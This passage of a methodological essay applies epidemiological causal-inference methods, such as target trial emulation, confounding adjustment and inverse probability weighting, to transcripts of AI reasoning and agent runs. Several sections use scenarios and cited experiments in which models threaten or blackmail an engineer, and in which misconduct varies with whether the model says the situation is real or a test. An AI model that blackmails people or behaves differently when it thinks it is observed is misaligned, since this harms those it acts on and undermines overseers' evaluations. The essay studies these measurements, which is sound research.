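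The contrast in the table is an intention-to-treat effect. A run that starts with "This situation is real" stays in that group even if the model later writes that it may be in a test. To estimate the per-protocol effect, the researcher would also have to account for why the model changed its view in some runs, since whatever changed it might also affect threats.

Suppose the researcher does 500 runs per sentence and finds threats in 30% of runs with the statement and 24% without it. The difference is 6 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 11.5. That would be fair evidence that the sentence increases threats in this scenario. It would not show whether believing the situation is real increases them, because the experiment changed only the words.

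Epidemiologists usually emulate a trial because they cannot run it. Researchers who still have the model and the environment it ran in can often run the experiment, using the middle column as their plan. The right-hand column is for researchers who have only the log, perhaps because the developer has retired the model or the incident involved a real customer's systems.

### Time zero and immortal time bias

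Searching the logs for "this is real" and comparing runs with and without the phrase would be quicker, but this method has no time zero. It counts the phrase wherever it occurs, even after a threat, so the comparison can be biased even if the phrase has no effect.

Consider 1,000 runs of an agent on a task. In 200 of them, the software crashes before step 10 and the run fails. In half of the remaining 800, the agent writes a certain phrase at step 10. The phrase has no effect on success, and half of these 800 runs succeed with or without it.

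| | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever wrote the phrase | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Never wrote the phrase | 600 | 200 | 33% |
| Reached step 10 and did not write it | 400 | 200 | 50% |

The phrase appears to raise the success rate by 17 percentage points. But a run had to reach step 10 to count as having written it, so all 200 early crashes had to fall in the other group. If the researcher starts the comparison at step 10 and includes only runs that were still going, the gap disappears.

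The bias is larger for common phrases. If 90% of the surviving runs contained the phrase, half of those 720 runs would still succeed. The "never" group would contain the other 80 survivors and the 200 crashes, and only 40 of those 280 runs (14%) would succeed. A stock expression found in nearly every long run could therefore seem to cause success.

The same arithmetic applies when the outcome is harmful, such as a threat to the engineer instead of a success, and the phrase is "this is real". The model sends no threat in a run that crashes early, so the rates are again 50% and 33%, and the phrase seems to make threats more likely. A researcher who expected that result might not think to look at the crashes.

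This is immortal time bias, the error that helped make statins appear to protect against cancer. To prevent it, *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) recommends making eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up happen at the same time. In the example of the 1,000 runs, all three happen at step 10. Runs that crash after step 10 must stay in the analysis, because the phrase might have affected whether they crashed. The result applies only to runs that reach step 10.

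In real logs, a model may write a phrase at any step, so researchers can treat each step as the start of a new small trial. At step 5, for example, they take the runs that are still going and have not yet used the phrase, and compare those that write it at that step with those that do not. They repeat this for the other steps and pool the results. One run can enter many of these trials, so the uncertainty estimates have to account for the repetition.

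If too few runs write the phrase at any one step, the protocol can include a grace period, so that the treatment becomes, for example, "writes the phrase within three steps". But a run that hasn't written the phrase by the second step is consistent with both strategies. If it crashes then, the researcher can't tell which group to count the failure in.

*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) explains a solution called clone-censor-weight. The researcher makes two copies of each run, assigns one to each strategy, and stops following a copy when the run departs from its assigned strategy. A crash at the second step therefore counts against both strategies. The runs that remain under a strategy may no longer be typical, so the researcher gives more weight to those that resemble the copies that dropped out. This weighting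 works only if the log records why some runs departed and others did not.

These choices can reverse a finding. Hansford and colleagues cite an analysis of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which a method with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56 (0.49 to 0.64), an apparently large benefit. When the researchers copied the design of a trial, they got 1.12 (0.96 to 1.28), compatible with the trial's result. In colon cancer, sorting patients by how much chemotherapy they had completed made a shorter course look much worse, with a hazard ratio of 3.33. Cloning and weighting brought the ratio to 0.96, the same as in the trial, but with a wide interval (0.43 to 2.14).

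Mistakes of this kind are common even among specialists. Hansford and colleagues report that more than 75% of 200 observational studies of drug treatments had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites the same research and gives a figure of 70% for design errors.

### How often emulations match real trials

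The best-known test of the method is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that emulated 32 drug trials with US insurance claims. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, by Wang and Schneeweiss, describes the procedure. For each trial, the researchers identified people who had just started one of the drugs and matched the groups on more than 100 characteristics. They publicly registered each protocol before looking at how the drugs related to the outcomes.

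Across the 32 trials, the correlation between the trial results and the emulations was 0.82 (0.64 to 0.91), where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. For 66% of the trials, the emulation's estimate fell within the trial's confidence interval. The researchers then divided the trials by how closely the claims data let them copy each trial's design and measurements.

| | Correlation with trial results | Estimate within the trial's interval |
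|---|---|---|
| All 32 trials | 0.82 | 66% |
| 16 closer emulations | 0.93 | 88% |
| 16 less close emulations | 0.53 | 50% |

The emulations varied in how closely they matched the trials. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug and cardiovascular disease, the hazard ratio was 0.87. The estimate from claims data was 0.57 before adjustment for patients' characteristics and 0.82 after it, so the adjustment removed most of the error. In IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, the drug reduced flare-ups, with a ratio of 0.85. The emulation's estimate was 1.13 (1.04 to 1.23), which would have led doctors to think that the drug was harmful.

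The figures are probably better than a typical researcher could expect. The project chose trials that looked possible to emulate, and its researchers divided the emulations into closer and less close ones after the fact. For 30 of the 32, the trial had already finished. The other two were real predictions, and both came close, with 0.91 against 0.98 in one trial and 1.35 against 1.28 in the other. But the second trial's interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

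A larger review found weaker agreement. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, with a wider variety of diseases and data sources. The correlation was 0.58 (0.43 to 0.69) overall and 0.83 (0.73 to 0.89) for the 62 closer emulations. The estimates were only 3% lower than the trials' on average, but this is because they erred in both directions, and a single study's estimate could be further off. The review may overstate the agreement, since researchers carried out the emulations after the trials' results were public and may have left some failures unpublished.

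All these figures concern medical treatments, so they do not show how often emulations based on transcripts succeed. They do suggest that a researcher should trust an emulation more when the data contain a good counterpart for every part of the protocol. AI researchers could measure their own success rate more cheaply than epidemiologists can, by estimating effects from logs and then running the corresponding experiments.

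### Errors that a better design cannot repair

*The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* states that emulation solves problems caused by incorrect design, but not those caused by limitations of the data. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation". Observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding, so Vart thinks the word suggests a closer resemblance to a trial than such data can achieve.

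A transcript may be missing the treatment itself, because some companies provide only a summary of a model's reasoning. If the treatment is a sentence stating that the scenario is real and the summary omits it, a researcher will place the run in the wrong group, and no choice of time zero will correct the mistake.

The researcher may also lack data on a common cause. Starting the comparison at step 10 removed the whole gap in success between runs with and without the phrase because the 800 of the 1,000 runs that reached that step were otherwise alike. If the model had written the phrase mostly on easy tasks, runs with the phrase would still have succeeded more often after step 10, and the researcher would have needed a record of how hard each task was.

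## Task difficulty and other common causes of behavior and outcome

Language models tend to think longer, check more and hedge more on hard tasks, and they also fail more often on them. Checking can therefore correlate with failure in stored transcripts even if it helps. This is confounding by indication, which also occurs in medicine when severely ill patients get more treatment and have worse outcomes.

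### A helpful check that looks harmful

Suppose a researcher has transcripts of 1,000 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones, and wants to know whether checking the answer makes success more likely.

| | With a check | Without a check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 95 of 100 succeed (95%) | 360 of 400 succeed (90%) | +5 points |
| Hard tasks | 160 of 400 succeed (40%) | 30 of 100 succeed (30%) | +10 points |
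| All tasks | 255 of 500 succeed (51%) | 390 of 500 succeed (78%) | −27 points |

Runs with a check do better than runs without one on both easy and hard tasks. When easy and hard tasks are pooled, runs with a check do 27 points worse, because 80% of them were on hard tasks, compared with 20% of the runs without a check.

The researcher can correct for this by standardization, which means taking the difference at each level of difficulty d and averaging the differences according to how common each level is:

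effect = Σ P(d) × [P(success | check, d) − P(success | no check, d)] = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 points

The runs in which the model checked its answer gained 9 points on average from checking. The average gain would be smaller if the model checked its answer on every task instead of on none, because most of the runs with a check were on hard tasks, where checking helps more. Both averages are correct, so the researcher has to decide beforehand which one answers the question.

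Either figure measures a causal effect only if the runs with and without a check were otherwise comparable at each level of difficulty, and they may not have been. The "hard" group could include both tasks the model usually solves and tasks it almost never solves, with most of the checks on the latter. Two attempts at the same task can also differ. The model might check in one of them because it has just reached an impossible result, which a task label wouldn't record.

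The type of task, like its difficulty, can be a common cause. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on agents that store records of past tasks, gives an example from a simulated household. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves records that mention a microwave, and the correct action is to go to the microwave. The records then predict the action even if they have no influence on it. Comparing runs within one type of task would remove this link, but only if the log includes each task's type.

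### Long reasoning and wrong answers

Many studies have compared the length of a model's reasoning with its accuracy, since length is easy to count. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), models were right more than 80% of the time when they wrote fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning and less than 30% of the time when they wrote more than 1,024. The paper suggests that long reasoning often reflects confusion. But these figures combine different questions, and hard questions could lead to both longer reasoning and more errors without any confusion. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also found that wrong answers were longer. It suggests that models may write more because they recognize a hard question, or that the additional text may introduce errors.

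One way to control for difficulty is to compare several answers to the same question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions led to longer reasoning, and that correct answers to any given question tended to be shorter than incorrect ones. Difficulty therefore explains some, but not all, of the overall association between longer reasoning and wrong answers.

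Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, examined ten models on math and science questions. They generated 16 chains of thought per question, subtracted the question's average length and correctness from those of each chain, and correlated the differences. In most of the models, shorter chains were more often correct. Chains that spent a smaller share of their text reviewing earlier steps were also more often correct, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite on math.

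*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that, on a given problem, accuracy first rises with reasoning length and then falls. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that length matters mainly on questions that a model solves some of the time. Accuracy was high at almost any length on easy questions and low at every length on the hardest ones.

All these comparisons hold the question fixed, but attempts at the same question can still differ. If a model makes an early mistake and writes a lot while trying to recover, the mistake causes both the length and the wrong answer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to remove some of these differences by pairing a shorter and a longer answer that the same model gave to the same question using the same plan. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy correlated at −0.25. Within the pairs, the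 link almost disappeared. Across 13 reasoning models, the longer answer was correct 0.5 percentage points (0.0 to 1.0) less often on a set of math problems.

For a few models, the longer answer did slightly better. The extra text in those successful answers more often contained checks, while restating or elaborating made no difference. So length seemed harmful in the raw data largely because of the kind of attempt that runs long. Even matched pairs can differ in other ways, because the models still set the length of their own answers.

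Feng, Kempe and colleagues measured the fraction of reasoning steps that belonged to abandoned approaches and found that a higher fraction predicted failure in all ten models. To test whether the relationship was causal, they sampled 64 answers to each problem and selected the one with the lowest fraction. This raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% on a math competition, which the paper presents as causal evidence. But selecting among finished answers doesn't change any of them, so accuracy could rise even if the fraction were only correlated with correctness. Choosing the answer with the most exclamation marks would also raise accuracy if correct answers happened to end with more of them.

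In their second experiment, the researchers intervened on chains of thought that had ended in a wrong answer. They cut out an abandoned attempt and let the model continue. With the first such passage removed, DeepSeek R1's success rate rose from 20.9% to 29.4%, which is evidence that the passages did harm. The effect would probably be smaller in a typical run, because the researchers picked failed runs, in which abandoned attempts are likely to have done more damage than usual.

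*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) advises against using reasoning length as a substitute for a measure of task difficulty, since models often write at length about questions they could have answered with little or no reasoning.

### Agents that take more steps

The same problem arises with the number of steps an agent takes. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzed 9,374 transcripts from 19 agents attempting the same 500 tasks. Each task was to fix a real bug in open-source software. Each agent combined a language model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools.

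Earlier studies had found that failed runs were longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same for all 19 agents they studied, by 14% to 112%. But every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve. When the researchers compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, failed runs were shorter than successful ones.

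| Comparison | Held fixed | Free to vary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's successes and failures | Agent | Task | Failed runs are longer for all 19 agents |
| Successes and failures on one task | Task | Agent | Successful runs are longer: 44.0 steps against 39.6 |

Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%). This doesn't show that taking more steps helps, because the identity of the agent confounds this comparison, just as difficulty confounds the first. Suppose one agent always takes 50 steps and solves 80% of tasks, while another always takes 30 and solves 20%. If they attempt the same tasks, the successful runs will average 46 steps and the failed ones 34, even if neither agent would benefit from taking more steps.

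An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 usually read code for about nine steps before its first edit, and it solved more than 78% of the tasks. An agent built on the older Claude 3 Opus began editing at once and solved 15%. Across all 19 agents, those that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of the run on tests (0.50).

Mehtiyev and Assunção consider these habits a better guide to success than length, and suggest using them to flag runs that are likely to fail. The habits may well work for that purpose, but the correlations do not show that a weak agent would improve if made to read first. A stronger model could be responsible for both the careful reading and the correct fix. This is a serious concern because, in the same study, changing the model within one framework moved the success rate by up to 51.5 points, and the agents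 kept much the same habits on simple and complex tasks.

A fairer comparison would hold both agent and task fixed, but that isn't possible with these data because each agent attempted each task only once. An analyst could adjust for each agent's average and each task's average together. That adjustment still wouldn't account for tasks that are unusually hard for one agent, and the agent may take more steps and fail on those tasks.

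The study also shows that difficulty is hard to measure. Twelve of the tasks that no agent solved required changing at most eight lines in a single file, and human annotators had estimated each would take less than an hour. An analyst who adjusted for the size of the fix or the human estimate would have treated these tasks as easy. The share of other agents that solve a task is a better measure, though it reflects what is hard for those agents.

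### Setting the length instead of observing it

Researchers who can run the model can set the length themselves instead of relying on the length the model produces on its own. If they test every length on the same questions, difficulty is the same at each length and cannot confound the comparison.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", separates evidence from interventions from observational evidence. In one part, the researchers capped the reasoning at various lengths and left everything else unchanged. In another, they let the model reason freely and sorted the results by reasoning length. Short reasoning differs between the two parts because a cap can cut the model off mid-thought, while an uncapped model stops on its own.

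Asking a model to reason for a certain length often fails to produce that length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to reason in 256 tokens, and it used 433. When asked for 1,024, it used 735. Accuracy on school math problems was the same whichever length was requested. This is a fair result about the effect of the request, much like an intention-to-treat analysis in medicine, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of length, because quadrupling the requested length raised the actual length by only 70%. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) therefore measures how much reasoning each setting produced instead of relying on the requested length.

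Results from experiments of this kind vary. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that raising reasoning effort made no significant difference on two tests of understanding other people's beliefs and intentions. In Wang and Reid's controlled experiments, a wordier version of the same reasoning usually improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points, but meaningless filler of the same length did not reproduce the gain.

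More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) gave seven models 45 questions under five instructions, which ranged from answering directly to reasoning in about 15 steps or without a limit. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 7,875 responses. Thirty-one questions, such as forecasts of unprecedented events, had no answer the model could work out, and a response counted as correct only if it chose "cannot be determined". The other 14 were ordinary arithmetic and probability problems.

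The models answered 77.1% of the unanswerable questions correctly when told to answer directly. Telling them to reason lowered accuracy by an average of 12.7 points on these questions and 1.7 points on the ordinary problems. Bogdan's coefficient for this contrast, which is negative if reasoning does more harm on the unanswerable questions, was −0.69. The harm was clear in three Qwen models and uncertain in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, while the smallest model, Phi-3.5, did better with reasoning. The result also became less certain when Bogdan let the effect of reasoning vary by question, with an interval of −1.03 to 0.15.

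Bogdan then repeated the analysis on the same responses, replacing the assigned length with the number of steps the models wrote. The coefficient changed to +0.42 (0.27 to 0.56), as though longer reasoning helped on the unanswerable questions. Bogdan had anticipated a problem and had made assigned length the main measure before collecting the data.

### Adjusting for something the treatment changes

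Adjusting for the number of steps can be misleading because that number depends both on the instruction and on how the attempt is going. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a researcher tells a model to be brief in 100 runs and to reason at length in another 100. In each group, half the runs go smoothly and 90% of those succeed. The other half get stuck and 30% of those succeed. The instruction has no effect on success, but it does affect length. When the model is told to be brief, only the stuck runs are long, while all runs are long when it is told to reason at length.

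| | Told to be brief | Told to reason at length |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 60 of 100 succeed (60%) | 60 of 100 succeed (60%) |
| Only runs that turned out long | 15 of 50 succeed (30%) | 60 of 100 succeed (60%) |

The first row correctly shows no effect. If a researcher compared only the long runs to "control for length", the second instruction would falsely appear to double the success rate, because the long runs in the first column are all stuck attempts, while half of those in the second column went smoothly. This is collider bias, created by the adjustment for length. If the instruction had worked by making the reasoning longer, length would have been a mediator, and the researcher still should not have held it fixed.

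Researchers should adjust for factors fixed before the treatment, such as task difficulty, but not for factors the treatment may have changed, such as the number of later steps, the length of the answer, and the errors the agent ran into afterward.

Bogdan estimated the effect of the steps themselves using an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the treatment. In the simplest case, the researcher divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment. If an instruction adds eight steps and lowers accuracy by 12 points, each added step lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. With the assigned instruction as the instrument, the coefficient was again negative, at −0.53 (−0.86 to −0.20). This estimate relies on the instruction affecting accuracy only through the number of steps. That is doubtful, because the instruction for 15 steps also included a request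 to consider "multiple angles", which could by itself lead a model away from "cannot be determined".

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) includes a tempting adjustment of this kind. The study tested Qwen3 models on explicit instructions with their built-in reasoning switched on and off. For rules about exact form, where one stray character can mean failure, reasoning lowered the success rate by 8.5 points. Reasoning also made some final answers much longer, which leaves more room for mistakes. When the comparison was limited to pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss was only about 2 points.

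The matching does not establish that length accounts for the other 6 points, because it discarded between 42% and 76% of the pairs, including those in which reasoning had changed the length most. Senthil Kumar warns against treating the result as a causal estimate. The effect of switching reasoning on is still 8.5 points. To check whether this effect was confined to long or short answers, Senthil Kumar grouped the tasks by the length of the answer with reasoning off, which switching reasoning on could not have changed. The losses appeared in most of the groups.

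### Reasoning mode and the identity of the model

Comparing different models can also make a feature appear to cause a difference that something else caused. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which a model offers emotional support. Other language models scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including whether the model listened before giving advice.

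Three models designed for reasoning scored about 2 points lower than related models designed for chat. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 2.21 points below GPT-5.4. The researchers at first concluded that reasoning made models worse at this task. But o3 and GPT-5.4 also differ in many other ways, including age and training.

Huang and colleagues then ran 11 models on the same scenarios with reasoning turned on and with it turned off. With reasoning on, three models did significantly better and none did significantly worse. The average change was +0.17 points (−0.17 to +0.57), which is incompatible with an average loss of 2 points. The researchers withdrew their earlier conclusion.

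The experiment measures the effect of using reasoning during a conversation. Training a model to reason might also change how it treats people, even when reasoning is off, and researchers cannot detect that by turning reasoning on and off in one model. They would need to compare copies of the same model trained with and without the reasoning training.

### When the same model succeeds and fails at the same task

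With repeated runs, a researcher can hold both the model and the task fixed, which Mehtiyev and Assunção could not do. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, with tools such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Lee asks whether the agent failed because it strayed from the usual way of doing the task and, in the subtitle, describes such straying as a "causal mechanism of agent failure".

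Lee defines the canonical tools for a task as those that appear in more than half of the successful runs. To avoid circularity, the main analysis leaves out runs by any model from the same family as the one under study. If T is the set of tools used in a run and C is the canonical set, the run's adherence is

A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

Adherence is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no tools. In the 488 combinations that Lee could analyze, adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs by the same model on the same task (0.043 to 0.077).

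Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain this gap. Lee argues that the remaining variation comes from the random sampling of tokens, which is unrelated to whether a run would succeed, so the gap must be causal. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because random sampling determines everything that differs between the runs, including how the agent interprets a file or whether it forgets an instruction. A misreading early in the run could lead the agent both to use unusual tools and to fail. The comparison would work like an experiment only if the runs had identical histories up to each choice of tool, but they soon diverge.

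The first tool call in a run comes closest to a randomized experiment, because little has yet happened to influence the choice. Lee found that runs starting with a less common tool succeeded 51.3% of the time (45.6% to 57.0%), about the average for these combinations. Lee cites this as evidence that the sampling was fair, and it also means that the choice of first tool had no detectable effect on success.

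The gap in adherence grew late in the runs, from close to zero a quarter of the way through to 0.015 at three quarters and 0.039 at the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, in which each unusual call makes the next one more likely. The next call was unusual 22.7 percentage points more often after an unusual call than after a canonical one. But an agent that is already failing may try one unusual tool after another because its earlier attempts have not worked. Its trouble with the task would then cause the drift, and the gap would still appear late.

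Part of the gap may come from how adherence is measured. In one task, the three canonical tools fetched data, wrote a file and declared the task done. A successful run used them and finished in six steps. A failed run made the same first five choices, then switched to a different tool for fetching data and made another 32 unusual calls. It failed because it never wrote the file, which also lowered its adherence.

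The evidence therefore supports an association between adherence and success within the same model and task. This is stronger evidence than most transcript comparisons can offer, but it does not justify calling the association causal. Lee acknowledges that an unrecorded difference between runs could produce both higher adherence and success, and proposes to test this by copying each run at the three-quarter mark, steering one copy back toward the canonical tools, and comparing the outcomes.

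Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at that point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody restarted any runs to obtain this figure, which assumes that adherence causes success and that the new runs would match the adherence of successful ones. Runs in the 515 combinations succeeded about 49% of the time overall. Even if the choice of tools had no effect, replacing the low-adherence runs with ordinary new attempts would therefore be expected to raise the success rate by about 4 or 5 points, roughly half of the predicted 8.8.

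## Estimating an effect from the log alone

Repeated runs of one task, like those that Lee compared, are as good as randomized only at points where their prefixes are still identical. A researcher therefore cannot estimate some effects from a log, however large it is.

### A small experiment at every token

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write the random draw of each token as a causal model. If s is the prefix, D(s) the model's list of probabilities for the next token and U the random input to the draw, the next token is

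T = f(D(s), U)

The software draws a new U for each token, independently of the others. The rest of the run, including the outcome Y, depends on the prefix, the token and later draws. Among runs with the same prefix, U alone determines which token appears, and U has no way to affect the outcome except through that token. Therefore

P(Y | do(T = t), s) = P(Y | T = t, s)

where do(T = t) means that a researcher forces the token to be t. The left side is what an experiment would measure, and the right side is a rate that anyone can count in a large enough log.

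The same reasoning applies to a sentence, which is a series of draws, and to a group of sentences that share a meaning. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) points out that causal questions about language models usually concern properties such as topic or style rather than single tokens. Suppose a researcher sorts the sentences that follow one prefix by whether they state that the situation is a test. Comparing the two groups gives the effect of making that statement in the wordings the model would use at that point.

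Other sources of randomness in agent runs include the servers that run the model and the environment it acts in (*What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, 2026). For example, a tool might have a fault that has not shown up yet but could affect the outcome. The fault can't confound a comparison of runs with the same prefix, because it could only affect the model's choices through the prefix. Doctors, by contrast, often act on impressions of a patient that they never write down.

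The equality concerns rates over many runs. Chatzi and colleagues also study what would have happened in one particular run. In their example, a model writes that its favorite color is blue and that blue is the color of the sea. When they change "blue" to "purple" and reuse the original random numbers, the model writes that purple is the color of lavender. An ordinary log is not enough to determine what would have happened, because different ways of turning random numbers into tokens can produce the same probabilities but different continuations after the same edit.

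Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that researchers only need to run the model again on the changed input, because the original output is irrelevant to what the model would have produced from that input. Reusing the random numbers from the original run favors outputs close to the original, which is unhelpful for finding changes that have large effects. Average effects are the same with either method.

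### Runs of the same prompt are not alike

Epidemiologists call this kind of design a conditionally randomized experiment. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example with 20 heart patients, in which investigators give patients in critical condition a 75% chance of a transplant and the others a 50% chance. Seven of the 13 patients with a transplant die, compared with three of the seven without one, so transplants appear to raise the risk of death by 26%. The apparent increase is due to confounding by indication, since the death rate among critical patients is the same with or without a transplant, and so is the rate among the others.

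Sampling from a language model is like running a trial in which the probability of treatment differs for every prefix, because the model's early reasoning can affect both what it writes later and what it does.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 runs of one prompt. The model's reasoning starts cautiously in half of them and boldly in the other half. The model then writes "this is a test" in 80% of the cautious runs and 20% of the bold ones. Misconduct occurs in 10% of cautious runs and 50% of bold runs, whether or not the model writes that sentence.

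| Opening | Sentence | Runs | Misconduct | Weight | Weighted runs | Weighted misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Yes | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 500 | 50 |
| Bold | Yes | 100 | 50 | 5 | 500 | 250 |
| Cautious | No | 100 | 10 | 5 | 500 | 50 |
| Bold | No | 400 | 200 | 1.25 | 500 | 250 |

The sentence has no effect here, but the raw rate of misconduct is 18% with it (90 of 500) and 42% without it (210 of 500). Someone who read these transcripts might conclude that models behave better when they think they are being tested.

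Inverse probability weighting corrects the comparison. Each run gets a weight of

w = 1 / P(what the model did at that point | prefix)

A bold run with the sentence had a 20% chance of containing it, so it counts five times, representing itself and four similar runs without the sentence. A cautious run with the sentence had an 80% chance, so it counts 1.25 times. After weighting, each opening is as common among runs with the sentence as among runs without it, and the rate of misconduct is 30% in each group (300 of 1,000).

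Standardization, which averages the rates for the two openings, also gives 30%. *Causal Inference* shows that the two methods are mathematically equivalent. However, standardization requires the outcome rate for each kind of history, while weighting requires the probability of the sentence, which researchers can sometimes get from the model.

### Finding the probabilities

Researchers can compute how likely a language model was to write a given sentence by putting the stored prefix back into the model and reading the token probabilities, whereas in medicine they have to estimate how likely a doctor was to prescribe a drug. The probability of one exact sentence is the product of its token probabilities. To estimate the probability of any sentence with a certain meaning, they can sample the next sentence a few hundred times and count how many samples have that meaning.

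This requires the model but not the environment in which it acted, so it could help with a run that took place in a customer's systems, which a researcher cannot rebuild. The researcher also doesn't have to decide which features of the earlier reasoning matter. In the example, the researcher could calculate the weights knowing only that some runs had an 80% chance of the sentence and others 20%, without labeling any run cautious or bold.

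A researcher who has only the text must estimate the probabilities from it, which is much harder. Every comparison needs overlap (also called positivity), meaning that runs with similar histories sometimes contain the sentence and sometimes don't. But in a log of long agent runs, hardly any two histories are the same. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) cites a proof that strict overlap disappears as researchers adjust for more characteristics, and raises the question of what this means for text.

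*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) shows a version of this problem in a simulation. The treatment depended on a single hidden characteristic, and every unit had a reasonable chance of being treated. Yet when the researchers adjusted for the full text, irrelevant words made the estimated probabilities of treatment unstable. In practice an analyst has to reduce each history to a few features, such as how the reasoning began and whether the agent had found private information, and the choice of features limits how good the estimate can be.

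Even when the probabilities are correct, the weighted runs can provide very little information. A common measure is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each run's weight, which gives the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. For the 500 runs with the sentence in the example, it is 320. If the model had written the sentence in only 1% of bold runs, five bold runs would contain it, each with a weight of 100. The 405 runs with the sentence would then be as informative as about 20 equally weighted runs.

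The weights also grow when the sentence could appear at several steps, because the analyst multiplies the probabilities for each step. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* gives the corresponding formula for patients who may start or stop a treatment at each visit. If a model has a 20% chance of writing the sentence at each of ten steps, it has an 11% chance of never writing it, and a run without the sentence gets a weight of about 9. If the probability at any step is zero, the weight is undefined.

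### Missing text and impossible text

The argument depends on having the full prefix, but many companies hide or summarize their models' reasoning. *TRACE* (2026), a study of how to score reasoning, mostly uses open models for this reason. If a log omits the opening of the reasoning, the analyst in the example cannot correct the 18% and 42% figures.

Adjusting for a summary of the opening may remove less of the bias than one would expect. Suppose the summary correctly describes the opening as cautious or bold in 80% of runs, and its errors are unrelated to what happens later. An analyst who adjusts for this description estimates 21% misconduct with the sentence and 39% without it. The gap shrinks only from 24 points to about 18, although the true effect is zero.

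Sampling settings can also keep some text out of the log. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens. With a setting called top-p, for example, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit and never draws the rest. Macar and colleagues set this limit at 95% in their blackmail experiments. If every token that could start a remark about testing falls outside the limit, no run with that prefix will contain the remark, however many runs the log has.

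An analyst also has to use the probabilities from which the software drew the token. These depend on a setting called temperature, which makes likely tokens more or less dominant. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have about 88% and 12% at 0.7, the temperature that Macar and colleagues used. The correct weight for the rarer token is then about 8 instead of 5.

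### One label for many sentences

A label such as "says it is a test" can cover both "this is a test, so I should follow the rules" and "this is a test, so nobody can get hurt". If the first lowers misconduct by 10 points, the second raises it by the same amount, and they are equally common, the estimated effect is zero. That is correct as an average over the model's wordings, but it doesn't describe the effect of either one.

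Epidemiologists have the same problem with treatments that come in several versions. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* notes that even an unbiased estimate is hard to interpret when it averages over different traditions and styles of ritual. *Examining the causal mediating role of brain pathology* uses the example of diabetes, which can have different causes, and cites a more lenient view that multiple versions are acceptable if they lead to the same outcome. An analyst of transcripts can test whether they do by splitting a label into narrower ones and checking whether the estimates agree.

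### Which runs the log contains

Researchers and companies often save the runs that went wrong. Macar and colleagues began their blackmail analysis with 20 runs from each model, all of which ended in blackmail. They could still make valid comparisons because they sampled new continuations from those runs, though the effects might differ in runs that were heading toward other outcomes. An analyst with only the stored runs would have had no runs without blackmail to compare them with.

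Including some ordinary runs helps, provided that only the outcome affects which runs get saved. Suppose an archive keeps every run with misconduct from the example and a random tenth of the rest. Among cautious runs, misconduct appears in 53% of those with the sentence (40 of 76) and 53% of those without it (10 of 19). Both rates are far above the true 10%, but their odds ratio, which compares the odds of misconduct with and without the sentence, is still 1. Epidemiologists use this property in case-control studies, which combine people who have a disease with a sample of people who don't.

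The comparison fails if the sentence also affects which runs get saved. Suppose reviewers archive every run that contains misconduct or mentions testing, and no others. Every archived run without the sentence then contains misconduct. The misconduct rates in the archive would be 18% with the sentence and 100% without it, and adjusting for the opening would not help.

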